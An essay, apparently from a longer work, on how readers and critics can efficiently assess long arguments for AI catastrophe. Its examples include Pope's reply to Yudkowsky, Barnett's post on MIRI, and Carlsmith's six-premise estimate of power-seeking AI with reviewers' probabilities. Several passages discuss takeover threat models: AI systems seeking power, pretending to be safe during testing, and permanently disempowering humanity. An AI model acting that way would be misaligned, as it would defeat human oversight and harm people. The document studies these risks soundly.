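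*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses hypothetical numbers in a similar way. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The paper gives made-up probabilities to some of the claims in a safety case, then calculates how much refuting each of two doubts about a higher claim would raise confidence in that claim. Refuting one adds 0.08 and refuting the other adds 0.03. The figures themselves are unreliable, but the method shows which doubt is more worth working on, and its users can check whether the order changes when they change their guesses.

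Verbal grades are usually better when the reader can't defend a range for each input. If exposure (the chance that a flaw would have drawn a refutation by now) is below 0.1, the lack of a refutation is hardly evidence, since it raises a 30% estimate to at most 32.3%. Between 0.1 and 0.5 it is weak evidence, which at most doubles the odds. It becomes substantial only above 0.5, and a reader should normally be able to name critics who checked the argument before claiming that grade. A reader who can't name anyone who checked the whole argument should use the lowest grade, however large its audience.

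The formula also leaves out all evidence except the absence of replies. A successful prediction, or an experiment that supports one of the argument's premises, can change the reader's estimate far more than the absence of replies, with much less work than reading the literature again.

It may also matter who reports the silence. Milstead discusses a 19th-century critic of Christianity who argued that an early bishop didn't know certain gospels because a later historian never mentions that he did. J. B. Lightfoot replied that this takes the historian's silence as proof of the bishop's silence, and the bishop's silence as proof of ignorance. Milstead therefore needs six chances instead of three, and if each is 0.6, the silence is very weak evidence. A reader who relies on a defender's word that nobody has refuted an argument is in a similar position. Even if critics had examined the argument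 well, the reader would hear of a refutation only if the defender had come across it, accepted that it was one and been willing to mention it. If the chances of these are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9, exposure falls from 0.648 to 0.204, and the result from 54.9% to 35.0%.

### Acting on whatever is unrefuted

Temple would reject the calculation because he thinks people should act on ideas that have no known refutation instead of scoring them. *Arguments Should Be Decisive Criticisms* adds the condition that a person can find no decisive error in the idea "despite trying". *Paths Forward*, a draft that draws on Temple's philosophy, tells people to ask of any idea they hold, "If I'm mistaken about this idea, how will I find out?" This question is useful for judging how much an argument has been exposed to criticism. If the answer is that someone would surely have pointed out the mistake by now, the next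 step is to ask who would have done so.

The two approaches differ on what to do when several incompatible ideas have no known refutation. Temple advises using any of them, or setting a more ambitious goal that might rule some of them out. This works for choosing between two four-bedroom houses, but less well for choosing between an argument that governments should halt AI development and an argument that doing so would be a serious mistake. Someone who picks one of these arguments at random may do serious harm, and one of the few things that could help them choose is how closely people have examined each. Temple could reply that they should keep criticising both until only one survives. This is reasonable advice, but following it could take a few hundred hours, which many people don't have.

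### Refusing to be moved

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defended nearly the opposite policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), which he later reposted, slightly edited, on Slate Star Codex. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and found it so obviously correct that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. He then found the rebuttals just as obviously correct, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. He stopped going back and forth after reading other crackpots, whose theories were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky's but contradicted it and one another. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to accept what professors of archaeology said.

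Alexander gives a reason that fits the discount formula. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, finding an argument convincing is no evidence either way, and the listener should keep the belief he started with. A reader's own search for flaws is also a test, and its sensitivity depends on the reader. An amateur with a 5% chance of spotting the flaw in a long argument should go from 30% confidence to only 31.1% after reading it carefully and finding nothing wrong. Someone who is very impressed by an argument because he can't answer it probably overestimates his chance of spotting a flaw.

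People already treat some unrefuted arguments this way. Alexander says he has never heard a coherent argument against Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, which concerns whether we are living in a computer simulation, or against the doomsday argument, which infers from our place in history that humanity may not last long. He also says he has never met anyone who fully accepts them and lives accordingly. Philosophers might dispute the first claim, but the second seems fair.

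Keeping one's earlier belief is different from treating the argument as false, though, and Alexander conflates the two. He says that if someone insisted on telling him a new theory of the Early Bronze Age, he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that it was right. His reasoning supports only keeping his earlier belief. If a reader thought an argument for catastrophe had a 30% chance of being sound, then read it and couldn't judge it, they should still think 30%. That would be enough to matter for many decisions about AI. By the same policy, a reader who can't judge the case against catastrophe should ignore how convincing it sounds.

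Alexander could also defer to archaeologists, who largely agree about Velikovsky. People who study AI disagree widely about the risk, so a reader who defers to experts still has to choose which ones. Alexander limits the policy, saying that he trusts his own reason in most cases other than notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He is also glad that some people never adopt it, because only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

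## Answering a long argument without answering all of it

A reader who can't judge a long argument may do best to keep their original belief, but somebody has to check the argument for anyone to learn whether it is sound. A complete answer to a book-length case might take 72 to 280 hours, which few people can spare. A critic with one free week can still publish something useful by answering one part of the argument, as long as that part matters and readers can see which parts the critic hasn't answered.

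### A procedure for a bounded rebuttal

Before writing, the critic should ask a defender of the argument which version they are willing to have judged. Otherwise defenders can reply that the critic answered the wrong version, and the critic may have to start again. If no defender will name a text, the critic has to choose one and explain the choice, as Barnett and colleagues did with Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The choice is probably a bad one if the critic made it mainly because the text was easy to attack, or if people who accept the argument say they would never rely on that text.

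The critic should then restate the argument in half a page and ask the defender to confirm it, to avoid spending a week on a position that nobody holds. There is a precedent in the last of MIRI's 2021 conversations, which Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah began with summaries of Yudkowsky's earlier debate with Ngo. Shah discussed his summary with the participants, revised it, and published it in a newsletter. Confirmation doesn't catch every misunderstanding. The blogger whom Harms was answering had agreed to a paraphrase, but Harms still misjudged what the blogger meant by reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the critic should ask about the important terms as well. Something is wrong if the defender corrects every draft without accepting any, or accepts one so vague that no objection could apply to it.

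The critic next chooses a premise that the conclusion depends on, because an objection to anything else leaves the argument's support in place. It helps to ask the defender how much less confident they would be in the conclusion if the premise were false. If the defender later concedes the objection but says that nothing has changed, either the conclusion didn't depend on the premise or the defender's earlier answer was misleading. Readers can tell which if that answer is in writing.

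The critic should also say what would still hold if the objection is right, so that readers don't mistake a refutation of the argument for a disproof of its conclusion. Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (March 2023) has a good example. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed making AIs love humans by rewarding the AIs when people look and sound happy. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Pope argues that this objection depends on unproven beliefs about how rewards shape an AI's goals, but adds that he doubts Hibbard's scheme would work. If readers still think Pope endorsed the scheme, he should make the disclaimer more prominent.

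Finally, the critic should announce how many replies they will answer. *Do Not Start Arguments You Cannot Finish*, a post by somebody who works in AI safety, repeats a rule that an argument needs four levels: a claim, a critique, a critique of the critique, and a critique of that. A critic who publishes an objection should therefore expect to answer the defender's reply at least once. The post offers no good way to deal with people who keep responding because they have more free time, except to note that readers may get bored. Announcing a limit in advance partly solves this problem, because stopping after two replies then doesn't look like a concession. The limit shouldn't cover corrections, though, and a critic who has misread the text should fix the mistake however late somebody points it out. The limit has failed if the critic breaks it to get the last word, or uses it to avoid addressing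 a real error that a reply has exposed.

The table gives guesses for a text of about 10,000 words, roughly the length of Yudkowsky's list of 43 reasons.

| Step | Low | High | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the text | 1 | 3 | average speed, or slowly with notes |
| Learning the background | 2 | 8 | a few essays the defender names, or the 50 selected ones |
| Restating and confirming | 3 | 8 | one draft, or several |
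| Checking one premise | 2 | 8 | two hours, or eight |
| Writing the reply | 4 | 10 | half a day, or more than a day |
| Answering defenders | 2 | 6 | two replies of one to three hours each |
| Total | 14 | 43 | |

This is roughly 15% to 19% of the hours for a full answer to the foom debate. Only about 30% of the time saved comes from checking one premise instead of ten. The rest comes from a shorter text, a shorter reply and the limit on the exchange. If the premise turns out to be sound, the critic can still publish a careful report saying so, which is useful evidence too. The procedure works best on an argument that is a single chain of steps, because refuting one premise is then enough to refute the argument.

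### Pope's reply to a podcast

In early 2023 Yudkowsky said on the Bankless podcast that AI was nearly certain to end humanity. Pope, who put the chance of doom at around 5%, had seen people complain that optimists didn't engage with the pessimists' specific arguments. He called himself an "alignment insider" and set out to answer those arguments, which outsiders rarely did. He went through the podcast in order and disputed about sixteen of Yudkowsky's claims, including those about how widely possible minds differ and what progress in the game of Go shows.

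The post is about 12,000 words long with its footnotes, but Pope added about 2,300 of those later, in two passages. Yudkowsky therefore had around 10,000 words to read, which takes about 42 minutes at average speed. If he had spent an hour answering each claim, he would have needed two working days. He commented that the post was "kinda long" and asked which part Pope considered strongest, so that he could use it as a sample to judge whether the post held up.

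Several readers were annoyed. One, who had donated to MIRI and mostly agreed with Yudkowsky about the risk, found it ironic that he complained about length, and said the response slightly lowered their estimate of the probability of doom. Others defended him. One pointed out that he had already argued at length with Christiano, Ngo and Shah, so he could expect to learn little from one more critic, and that offering to answer one point was better than not answering at all.

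Pope pointed Yudkowsky to his section on self-improvement, where he was "pretty sure you're just wrong". He said he would be most interested in an answer to his much longer discussion of evolution, but let Yudkowsky choose depending on how much time he had.

On the podcast, Yudkowsky described how quickly AI overtook the best human Go players, and remarked that this happened without an AI that "gets smarter as you run it". Pope took him to be denying that models improve as developers train them. He answered in about 250 words that they do, and that training also makes them better at learning from further data. Yudkowsky replied in 34 words that Pope had completely misunderstood him. Yudkowsky had meant that GPT-4 does not get smarter each time somebody runs a copy of the finished model.

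Pope thanked him and admitted he had never thought of this reading. He saw a person's lifelong learning and a single run of a trained model as completely different things. He then quoted the correction in the post and added more than 900 words arguing that the clarified claim failed too. Developers usually separate an AI's attempts at a task from the updates that improve it, but they don't have to. For example, DeepMind could have updated its Go program during games instead of after them. Some researchers build systems that learn continuously, and according to Pope these aren't massively more data-efficient. He concluded that the first developer to try this would not get a large, sudden gain. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that attempts up to 2023 had not produced such a gain.

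The discussion of evolution mattered more to the case for doom. Yudkowsky often argues that evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but they ended up wanting other things, such as ice cream, so training an AI for one goal may give it another. Pope answers that evolution shaped the genome, which sets up how a person learns, while AI training directly changes the weights, the numbers that store what the AI has learned. The human counterpart of the weights is the connections in the brain, which each generation develops afresh from its own experience. Prehistoric people who liked gazelle meat and modern people who like ice cream are therefore two sets of learners that received different rewards, rather than one trained system that changed its behaviour in a new environment. If Pope is right, the ice cream example is little evidence about whether an AI that behaves well in training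 will keep behaving well afterwards.

### The objection that a podcast was the wrong target

Yudkowsky was also surprised that anyone would choose to answer an unscripted podcast meant to introduce his ideas to the public. He suggested that Pope instead pick one item from Yudkowsky's list of 43 reasons. Pope had already done so seven months earlier, in a post on item 16. In that item, Yudkowsky says that training an AI hard on an exact goal doesn't make it pursue that goal in new conditions, and he gives evolution as the only known case. Pope said that in those seven months the post had drawn less than 5% as many comments as his podcast critique drew in a day.

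The number of comments doesn't measure quality. Another user suggested that people discuss off-the-cuff remarks because finding flaws in them is fun. But Pope had followed Yudkowsky's advice before he received it, and hardly anyone had noticed.

The right text to answer depends on whose mind the critic wants to change. One commenter thought Pope was addressing the podcast's listeners, who had now heard a simplified version of Yudkowsky's argument. Another pointed out that the podcast never mentioned the list, so listeners could hardly have gone to it. For them, the podcast was the right text. Yudkowsky's objection is stronger if the critique is meant to refute the best version of his case, which Pope knew because he had read the list. A critic can serve both audiences by quoting the popular version and then citing the passage in the canonical text that makes the same claim.

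It can also be hard to establish what somebody meant in a recording. Yudkowsky says that if you are wrong about something while building your first rocket, it would be surprising if your mistake made the rocket go twice as high. Pope first took this as a remark about Yudkowsky's own mistakes and thought it badly wrong, because a pessimist who discovers an error in his reasoning should on average become more hopeful. He saw only when he read his own transcript that Yudkowsky might have meant the optimists' mistakes, in which case Pope had little objection. He answered both versions.

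### Judging a critique by its strongest part

Asking for the strongest part saved Yudkowsky a lot of time. He could read the passage in about a minute, and his answer corrected a misreading that he might never have addressed if doing so had required two days of work. Pope and his readers also learned what the podcast remark meant. Unlike "read the Sequences", this was a request the other side could meet in a sentence or two.

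The method is also biased towards misreadings, because critics are often surest that a claim is wrong when they have misread it. Suppose Pope misread two of the sixteen claims he disputed, and that 80% of misread claims look obviously wrong to a critic, against 20% of claims the critic has understood. On average, 1.6 misread claims and 2.8 understood ones would then look obviously wrong. A critic who picks one of these has about a 36% chance of picking a misreading, compared with 12.5% for a random pick from all sixteen. These figures are invented, but as long as misread claims look more absurd than others, a critic's surest objection is more likely than average to rest on a misunderstanding.

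Showing that the sampled objections are wrong is also weak evidence about the rest of the critique, because one correct objection to an essential premise is enough to refute an argument. If four of Pope's other objections concerned essential premises, and each independently had only a 10% chance of being right, there would still be a 34% chance that at least one was.

Onlookers may nevertheless judge the whole critique by the sample. One reader set aside some time to understand the arguments of Pope and his allies, didn't manage it, and looked instead at exchanges that were easier to follow. The reader concluded that Pope sometimes misunderstood simple things Yudkowsky said, which made people less inclined to work through his harder arguments, and that Yudkowsky didn't take the time to understand Pope when his wording was loose. It's reasonable to infer that Pope probably misread other claims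 too, but his argument about genomes and weights could be right even if he misunderstood much of the podcast.

The person who picks the sample can also bias it. A defender can choose the weakest objection, and a critic can choose one that is easy to win but doesn't affect the conclusion. A random choice fairly reflects the critic's general reliability but may turn up a trivial objection. It would be better for the defender to name the premises that matter and for the critic to choose the best objection to any of them. Pope came close to this by preferring the evolution section for its bearing on the argument. If he had named only that section, the exchange might have dealt with item 16 of the list instead of the meaning of a remark about Go.

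Defenders can save time by letting somebody else answer. According to a later commenter, another LessWrong user replied to Pope at length, and Yudkowsky called those answers "pretty decent" without writing his own. This gives the critic a text to respond to only if the defender says which answers he accepts.

### The dispute over what MIRI had claimed

Pope's misreading took 34 words to correct because the author could say what he had meant. In October 2023 Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, published *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, about claims that Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger had made years before. Barnett separated three problems. An AI might fail to understand human values, it might understand them and not care about them, or its makers might be unable to write down a function that judges outcomes roughly as an ordinary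 person would. He argued that MIRI had expected the third to be hard. GPT-4 could already give people fairly reliable judgments of which outcomes were good, so he thought MIRI should now consider alignment somewhat easier than it had before.

Barnett knew that readers would confuse the function with mere understanding. His post now opens with a warning that he is not saying MIRI thought AIs would fail to understand human values, and that this claim should not be the one thing readers remember. He repeated the distinction in the text and supported his reading with thirteen footnotes, nearly as long as the post itself, that quote talks, technical papers, essays and old comments. The main evidence includes a talk in which Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom floods a room because its instructions were incomplete, and called it a "pretty realistic" depiction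 of AI.

Many readers still misunderstood Barnett. Mowshowitz posted a draft newsletter item summarising the argument, another user told him he had missed a subtler claim, and a third asked what that claim was. Somebody then set out a caricature and an accurate version of each side's position, in less space than most of the comments. Barnett might have avoided much of the dispute if he had agreed on such a summary with someone from MIRI before publishing. He did offer to replace his own "caricature" of MIRI's view with real quotations if its researchers objected, but the argument had already started by then.

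Some of the evidence could be read in more than one way. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a line saying that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. This can be read as a failed prediction, because language models now handle English well and don't control the planet. A commenter replied that the context was chess, where computers took a few decades to go from making legal moves to beating grandmasters, and that the prediction was still on track on that scale.

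The argument also covered Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, in which someone wishes to get their mother away from the centre of a building and forgets to wish for her to survive. Barnett took the essay as evidence that MIRI thought it hard to specify what people want. A reviewer later reported that Yudkowsky had added a disclaimer denying that the essay was a parable about AI, and found the denial implausible. Another reader preferred to keep reading it as a parable whatever Yudkowsky said. Everyone had the same text, but they still disagreed about what it meant.

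A year later, Barnett stood by his conclusion but said he had been "too careless" with his language. He also thought it had been a mistake to reply within MIRI's framing. He restated his main point without naming anyone in particular. Around 2015, he wrote, people who theorised about AI safety commonly expected an AI to follow its given goal so literally that the result would be disastrous, but language models usually do what their users mean. One reviewer called the original post extremely important but thought the discussion had "essentially failed to make progress", and blamed Barnett's confrontational tone. Another blamed the people who had attacked him for claims he never made.

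Barnett had written in the post that MIRI's current arguments mattered far more than its arguments from ten years earlier. A critic who agrees can ask defenders what they believe now and test that, without any footnotes about 2010. The history does matter for judging whether a forecaster's predictions have held up, or whether people have changed their minds without admitting it, but that is a separate project, and thirteen footnotes weren't enough to settle it.

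### Rebutting the content or the technique

A critic with room for only one kind of reply can either answer an argument's claims or expose the rhetorical technique that makes it sound convincing. The psychologists Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch compared these replies in six online experiments, published in 2019, that included 1,773 participants in the analysis. In five of the experiments a speaker argued against a vaccine, and in the sixth against taking action on climate change. They randomly assigned participants to one of four versions of the discussion. In one, no advocate for science replied to the speaker. In the others, an advocate gave facts about the topic, named the speaker's rhetorical technique, or did both.

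For example, the speaker might demand that a vaccine be 100% safe. An advocate could answer the content by describing the vaccine's safety record, or answer the technique by calling the demand an "impossible expectation", since no medical product could meet it. The other techniques on the researchers' list were fake experts, conspiracy theories, selective evidence, and misrepresentation or false logic.

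Participants rated their attitude and their intention to act before and after the discussion. On average, attitudes became less favourable by 0.32 standard deviations and intentions by 0.21. The decline was greatest when nobody replied. Naming the technique reduced it by 0.31 standard deviations on both measures, and giving the facts reduced it by 0.21 for attitudes and 0.33 for intentions. Doing both reduced the decline by only 0.14 more for attitudes and 0.09 more for intentions than doing one, and both confidence intervals included zero. Neither kind of rebuttal seemed to backfire, even with audiences that distrusted vaccines.

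These results favour short replies. An advocate who used one method did about as well as one who used both, and one who stayed away did worst. Because the same five techniques recur across subjects, Schmid and Betsch suggest that an advocate need prepare only five messages and can reuse them. In one of their sample exchanges, the reply that uses both methods takes about 165 words to answer about 110, far below a ratio of ten to one. They also warn advocates not to expect too much, since in five of the six experiments the discussion usually left audiences less favourable than before, even with a reply.

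Much of this may not carry over to arguments about AI risk. Schmid and Betsch chose subjects on which scientists agree, so they already knew which speaker was wrong. Nobody knows which side is wrong about AI catastrophe, and either side can accuse the other of using a technique. A sceptic might say that Yudkowsky demands impossible guarantees of safety, but he says in his list that he isn't asking for provable or perfect alignment, only for an AI that doesn't almost certainly kill everyone. And naming a technique refutes an argument only if the argument depends on it. Someone worried about AI might say that sceptics quote only the failed predictions of doom, which could be true of a particular essay and still leave its main argument intact.

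The experiments also measured how people felt right after a short exchange, not whether they could tell a good argument from a bad one. A persuasive reply would presumably have moved them even if the argument it answered was sound. A critic can borrow the format of one short, well-aimed reply, but still has to check the premise first.

### Debate policies

Temple has a more formal way to limit the work of answering critics. He used to give people who argued badly many more chances, in case their next argument was good, but found that this took too much effort. He then published a debate policy, a written promise to debate anyone who meets certain conditions. One condition is using his preferred debate structure, which has rules about when either person may leave. For example, they may stop by mutual agreement or after a chain of five impasses, in which they get stuck, then get stuck on how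 to resolve that, and so on.

Temple reports that the policy saves him time. People he considers unserious don't want to accept formal rules, so they leave. He can also end an unpromising conversation without explaining why, because anyone he has misjudged can still invoke the policy. If he judges correctly 99% of the time, he no longer has to continue a hundred conversations to avoid missing the one good critic. He has a second policy in case the first is flawed, and he stays especially willing to discuss the rules themselves.

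Temple admits that a debate policy could take up more time for people who already end discussions freely, and he suggests that famous people set stricter conditions. His own experience is also limited evidence, because the people who refuse his rules may include good critics who dislike formal debates or can't spare the time. The graduate student who kept his disagreements with Yudkowsky private because he was anxious about posting might well have been one of them. Temple says that when someone says he is wrong but neither explains why nor points to a written criticism, neutral onlookers should side with him for now. That is much too strong if the critic was busy, because the silence is then almost no evidence for an untested argument.

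Learning the rules also takes work. One interested reader got lost in Temple's material on debate trees, diagrams in which each short statement replies to the one above it, and asked for pictures. Temple recommended about 20 hours of videos to give a better sense of his approach, though he suggested skimming them. Watching them in full would take longer than the low estimate for a whole bounded rebuttal. The tree itself is simpler than this suggests. Each person adds statements in their own words when they are ready, and nobody removes or edits a statement unless everyone agrees.

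People who write long arguments about AI could adopt a lighter version. They could name the few premises they think their argument most depends on, promise to answer one objection to those premises each month with at most two replies, and publish each exchange. They could then link to the old answer when an objection came up again, and new critics could see which objections had already been answered. Critics could also hold them to the promise, whereas nobody could hold Yudkowsky to his offer to answer one part of Pope's post if he had time.

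## Writing an argument so that others can check it cheaply

An author who promises to answer objections to a few named premises first has to name those premises in the argument. The author already knows what the argument depends on, and could probably do in a day most of the reconstruction that might take a critic a week. Several formats can help, though each reduces only part of a critic's work.

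### Being easy to argue with

Elizabeth van Nostrand, who checks the claims in non-fiction books on her blog, argues in *Epistemic Legibility* (2022) that being easy to argue with is a virtue separate from being right. She calls an argument legible when a reader can find the claims its conclusion rests on and work out how to check them. Her example of a very legible sentence, with invented details, gives an exact figure for England's GDP in 1700 and names the method and the tax records behind it. "Historically, England was rich" may be true, but it gives a reader nothing to look up.

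When a writer gives the reason for a claim, a critic can argue about that reason. Otherwise the critic has to imagine and answer every possible reason, and may still miss the real one. Van Nostrand's example is the early claim by health authorities, made without a source, that COVID-19 was not airborne because its particles were larger than 5 microns. A researcher eventually spent dozens to hundreds of hours on the question and concluded that the figure probably came from studies of tuberculosis, which has to get deeper into the lungs than most infections. By contrast, van Nostrand thinks Carol Dweck's book *Mindset* is very wrong but found it easy to criticise, because Dweck described her experiments in detail, down to the words of praise the children heard.

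A single undefined word can make an argument much harder to check. Van Nostrand expected James C. Scott's *Against the Grain*, a book about how grain made early states possible, to be the easiest she had ever checked. When she looked up his date for the first walled, territorial state, she found a walled city 3,000 years older. She then noticed he hadn't defined "state" in the introduction or the first three chapters. Yudkowsky's phrase "sufficiently powerful" causes the same problem.

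Legibility has drawbacks too. It takes time, it can make writing dull, and van Nostrand thinks that demanding it too early can kill a promising idea. Some good judgement is also hard to write out. The Go program AlphaGo chose its moves partly by searching through sequences of board positions, which a person could follow, and partly with a neural network whose evaluations nobody could explain step by step. Similarly, experienced researchers may have judgement they can't fully explain, as Harms suggested when he attributed Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism to years of looking for solutions.

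Writers also have a perverse incentive to be vague. Van Nostrand tends to walk away from illegible arguments, so she criticises the legible ones more, which she calls a tax on legibility. Anyone who compared two arguments by counting published objections would then favour the vaguer one. But when an argument attracts more critics, the lack of a refutation is stronger evidence for it. Suppose clear premises raise the chance that a qualified critic engages from 5% to 30%, and the critic's other chances stay at 60% and 50%. With twenty independent critics, the lack of a refutation would then raise a reader's confidence in the argument from 30% to 74%, compared with 36.7% if each critic had only a 5% chance of engaging.

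### Summaries

Defenders of long texts have written several summaries, which save reading time. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* makes the case in ten points and has more on the basics and less on open technical problems than Yudkowsky's list. *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps* (2026) is shorter.

Summaries leave out support and often combine several claims into one. The first of the ten points is that once people can build an AI with general intelligence and skill in science and engineering, it will probably vastly outperform humans immediately or very quickly. This combines a claim about how capable the AI will become with a claim about how quickly, and Hanson and Yudkowsky spent much of a book arguing about the speed. In the four-step version, the support for the first step is that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta AI have all named human-level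 or superhuman AI as their goal. A critic can confirm that in minutes. It is harder to judge whether the companies will succeed, and the answer given is "Without anybody to stop them, probably."

Critics of a summary are often told that the full version answers their point. An author can prevent this by linking each sentence of the summary to the passage that supports it. Criticising a summary that someone other than the original author wrote is riskier. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, for example, began as a course project on a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and a second person helped re-edit it. It may be accurate, but Carlsmith has no duty to defend its wording.

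Selecting essays has a similar weakness. The Sequence Highlights, 50 essays that LessWrong selected from the Sequences, save newcomers a lot of reading, but they are meant to introduce clear thinking, not to set out the premises of the case for AI risk. Someone who has read all 50 may still be told that they missed a necessary essay among the other 283.

### Numbered claims

Numbering the points of an argument saves work for both critics and defenders, who can write "point 8" instead of restating the point in a paragraph. It also lets readers respond quickly to a whole text by voting on each point. In 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team did this for every item on Yudkowsky's list. They published their votes and comments as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, stressing that these were their own opinions and not the company's.

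| Team's view | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 9 | An unaligned superintelligence could easily take over (2); training on an exact goal doesn't produce an AI that pursues it (16) |
| Most disagreement | 4 | Somebody must perform a pivotal act (6); a world that survives would probably have a plan by now (42) |
| Most disputed within the team | 16 | The world can't just decide not to build AGI (4); no weak AI could perform a pivotal act (7) |

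The other 14 items fell between these groups. If reading and voting on each item took two minutes, each researcher needed a little over two hours, and all eight needed about 17 hours. That is close to the low estimate for one bounded rebuttal, and the researchers covered every item.

The votes are less informative than they seem, because each person gave only one score per item. People often agreed with a statement but disagreed about how much danger it implied, and the team later wrote that it should have scored the two separately. For example, all four published comments on point 26, which Lawsen had called the worst so far, begin "mostly agree". One of them adds that discovering an AI's plan to kill us would massively change the situation. That was roughly Lawsen's objection, but a tally would have put Lawsen and that researcher on opposite sides.

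Two other shortcuts limit what a reader can learn. Some of the eight voted on the original arguments and others on one-sentence summaries, so they may not have been judging the same claims. The team also sorted each row of votes from agreement to disagreement to keep the voters anonymous, so a reader can't tell whether the people who doubted point 4 also doubted point 7, or whether one doubt explains several votes.

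Point 8, on how readily an AI's abilities carry over to other problems, was one of the nine items that eight experts agreed on most, but the LessWrong reviewer who regraded the list in *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* (2026) rejected it. A commenter on that post argued that training a model to be a good software engineer also makes it a good lawyer. The reviewer disagreed, and suggested that someone at an AI company could settle the question by stating what share of the gains from software training carries over to other work. The reviewer was sure that the companies had measured this. Nobody in the exchange had the figure, but they had turned point 8 into a question with a numerical answer.

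The organiser of the DeepMind survey hoped that other groups would repeat it. A few people asked for the template, but the organiser later found no sign that anyone had used it. The nearest recent equivalent is the 2026 regrading, which has one voter instead of eight but gives reasons throughout. *Community polls on alignment controversies II* asks forum users how far they agree with disputed claims, and uses footnotes to specify what a vote means. One footnote explains that a question is about where the next dollar is best spent, not which area matters more overall. A few notes like that would have improved the 2022 votes and taken very little effort to write.

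### Carlsmith's six premises

A premise list shows how claims fit together, which numbering alone doesn't. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the case for catastrophe as six premises about what will happen by 2070. Carlsmith gives a probability for each premise, conditional on the earlier ones being true. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. He calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

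1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%. Carlsmith told readers with other forecasts to substitute their own.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them: 80%. The main doubt was that collections of specialised systems might do the work instead.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy: 40%. He expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems, and was unsure how often a system would successfully pretend to be safe.
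4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%. Smaller failures might give people warning first, and companies would have strong reasons to avoid losses on that scale.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered: 40%. He pointed out that $1 trillion is only about six Hurricane Katrinas.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had: 95%. He said he hadn't thought about this one very much.

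The product is 5.1%, and he would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the premises. When he tried low and high figures for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what was on his mind.

A critic of Carlsmith's report has to reconstruct almost none of its argument. Carlsmith said he would be a lot less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one or more of the premises were false, so the critic knows that the conclusion depends on all six. The critic can also change the probability of one premise and immediately see how much the final estimate changes. For example, a reader who is 90% sure of the first premise and accepts the other probabilities gets a final estimate of 7.1%.

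Terms such as "much harder" and "strong incentives" are too vague to bet on, as Carlsmith acknowledged, so two people's probabilities for the same premise may not be comparable. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the premises. Doubling the probability of the third premise to 80% would account for the rise, but so would smaller increases for several premises, so a critic has to ask him what changed his mind.

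### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the report and published about a dozen of the reviews, two of them anonymous. In its *Alignment report reviewer questions*, it asked for rough probabilities in preference to words like "plausible" and "unlikely". In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put similar questions to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The table compares their median answers with those of Carlsmith and of Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author.

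| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | no separate figure |
| 3. Safe ones much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 95%, given only premise 1 |
| 4. Damage above $1 trillion | 65% | 25% | 95% for premises 4 to 6 together |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% | |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | |
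| All premises | about 5% | 1% | over 77% |

The table shows that the superforecasters found the first half of Carlsmith's argument more convincing than he did, which their lower overall estimate would not show on its own. Multiplying the probabilities of the first three premises gives 42% with their figures and 21% with his. For the last three, the products are 0.5% and 25%. They thought it more likely than he did that companies would build APS systems and have great difficulty making them safe, but they expected people to contain the results.

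The table also shows where more argument would help. If the superforecasters accepted Carlsmith's figure for premise 5 but kept their other figures, the product would rise eightfold. Accepting his figure for premise 4 or premise 6 instead would raise it less than threefold. Their 40% for premise 6 partly reflects a different kind of disagreement, about how bad an AI takeover would be rather than whether it will happen, so more evidence about AI might not change it.

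In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares put the risk about fifteen times as high as Carlsmith did. He also called the report "clear, extensive, and well-reasoned" and accepted that the risk was at least 5%, which taken alone sounds like an endorsement. Most of the gap comes from premise 3, to which he gave 95% and Carlsmith 40%, and from the last three premises combined, to which he gave 95% and Carlsmith 25%.

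The format exposed these disagreements but didn't resolve them. Carlsmith wrote that he hadn't moved heavily towards the superforecasters' estimates, because their written arguments had not persuaded him much and he was unsure how far to trust their raw numbers on such distant questions. Still, anyone who wants to continue the argument knows to start with premise 5, which would have been hard to learn from 21 essays.

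### The multiple-stage fallacy

The main objection to listing premises with probabilities is that multiplying them makes almost any conclusion look unlikely. Six premises at 80% each give 26%, although each is probable. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and Kaufman (2016) quotes his three complaints in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. People multiply the premises' separate probabilities instead of using the probability of each premise given that all the earlier ones are true. They forget that an event can happen in ways that skip some stages. And they tend to choose middling probabilities, so a sceptic can push any claim towards zero by adding stages.

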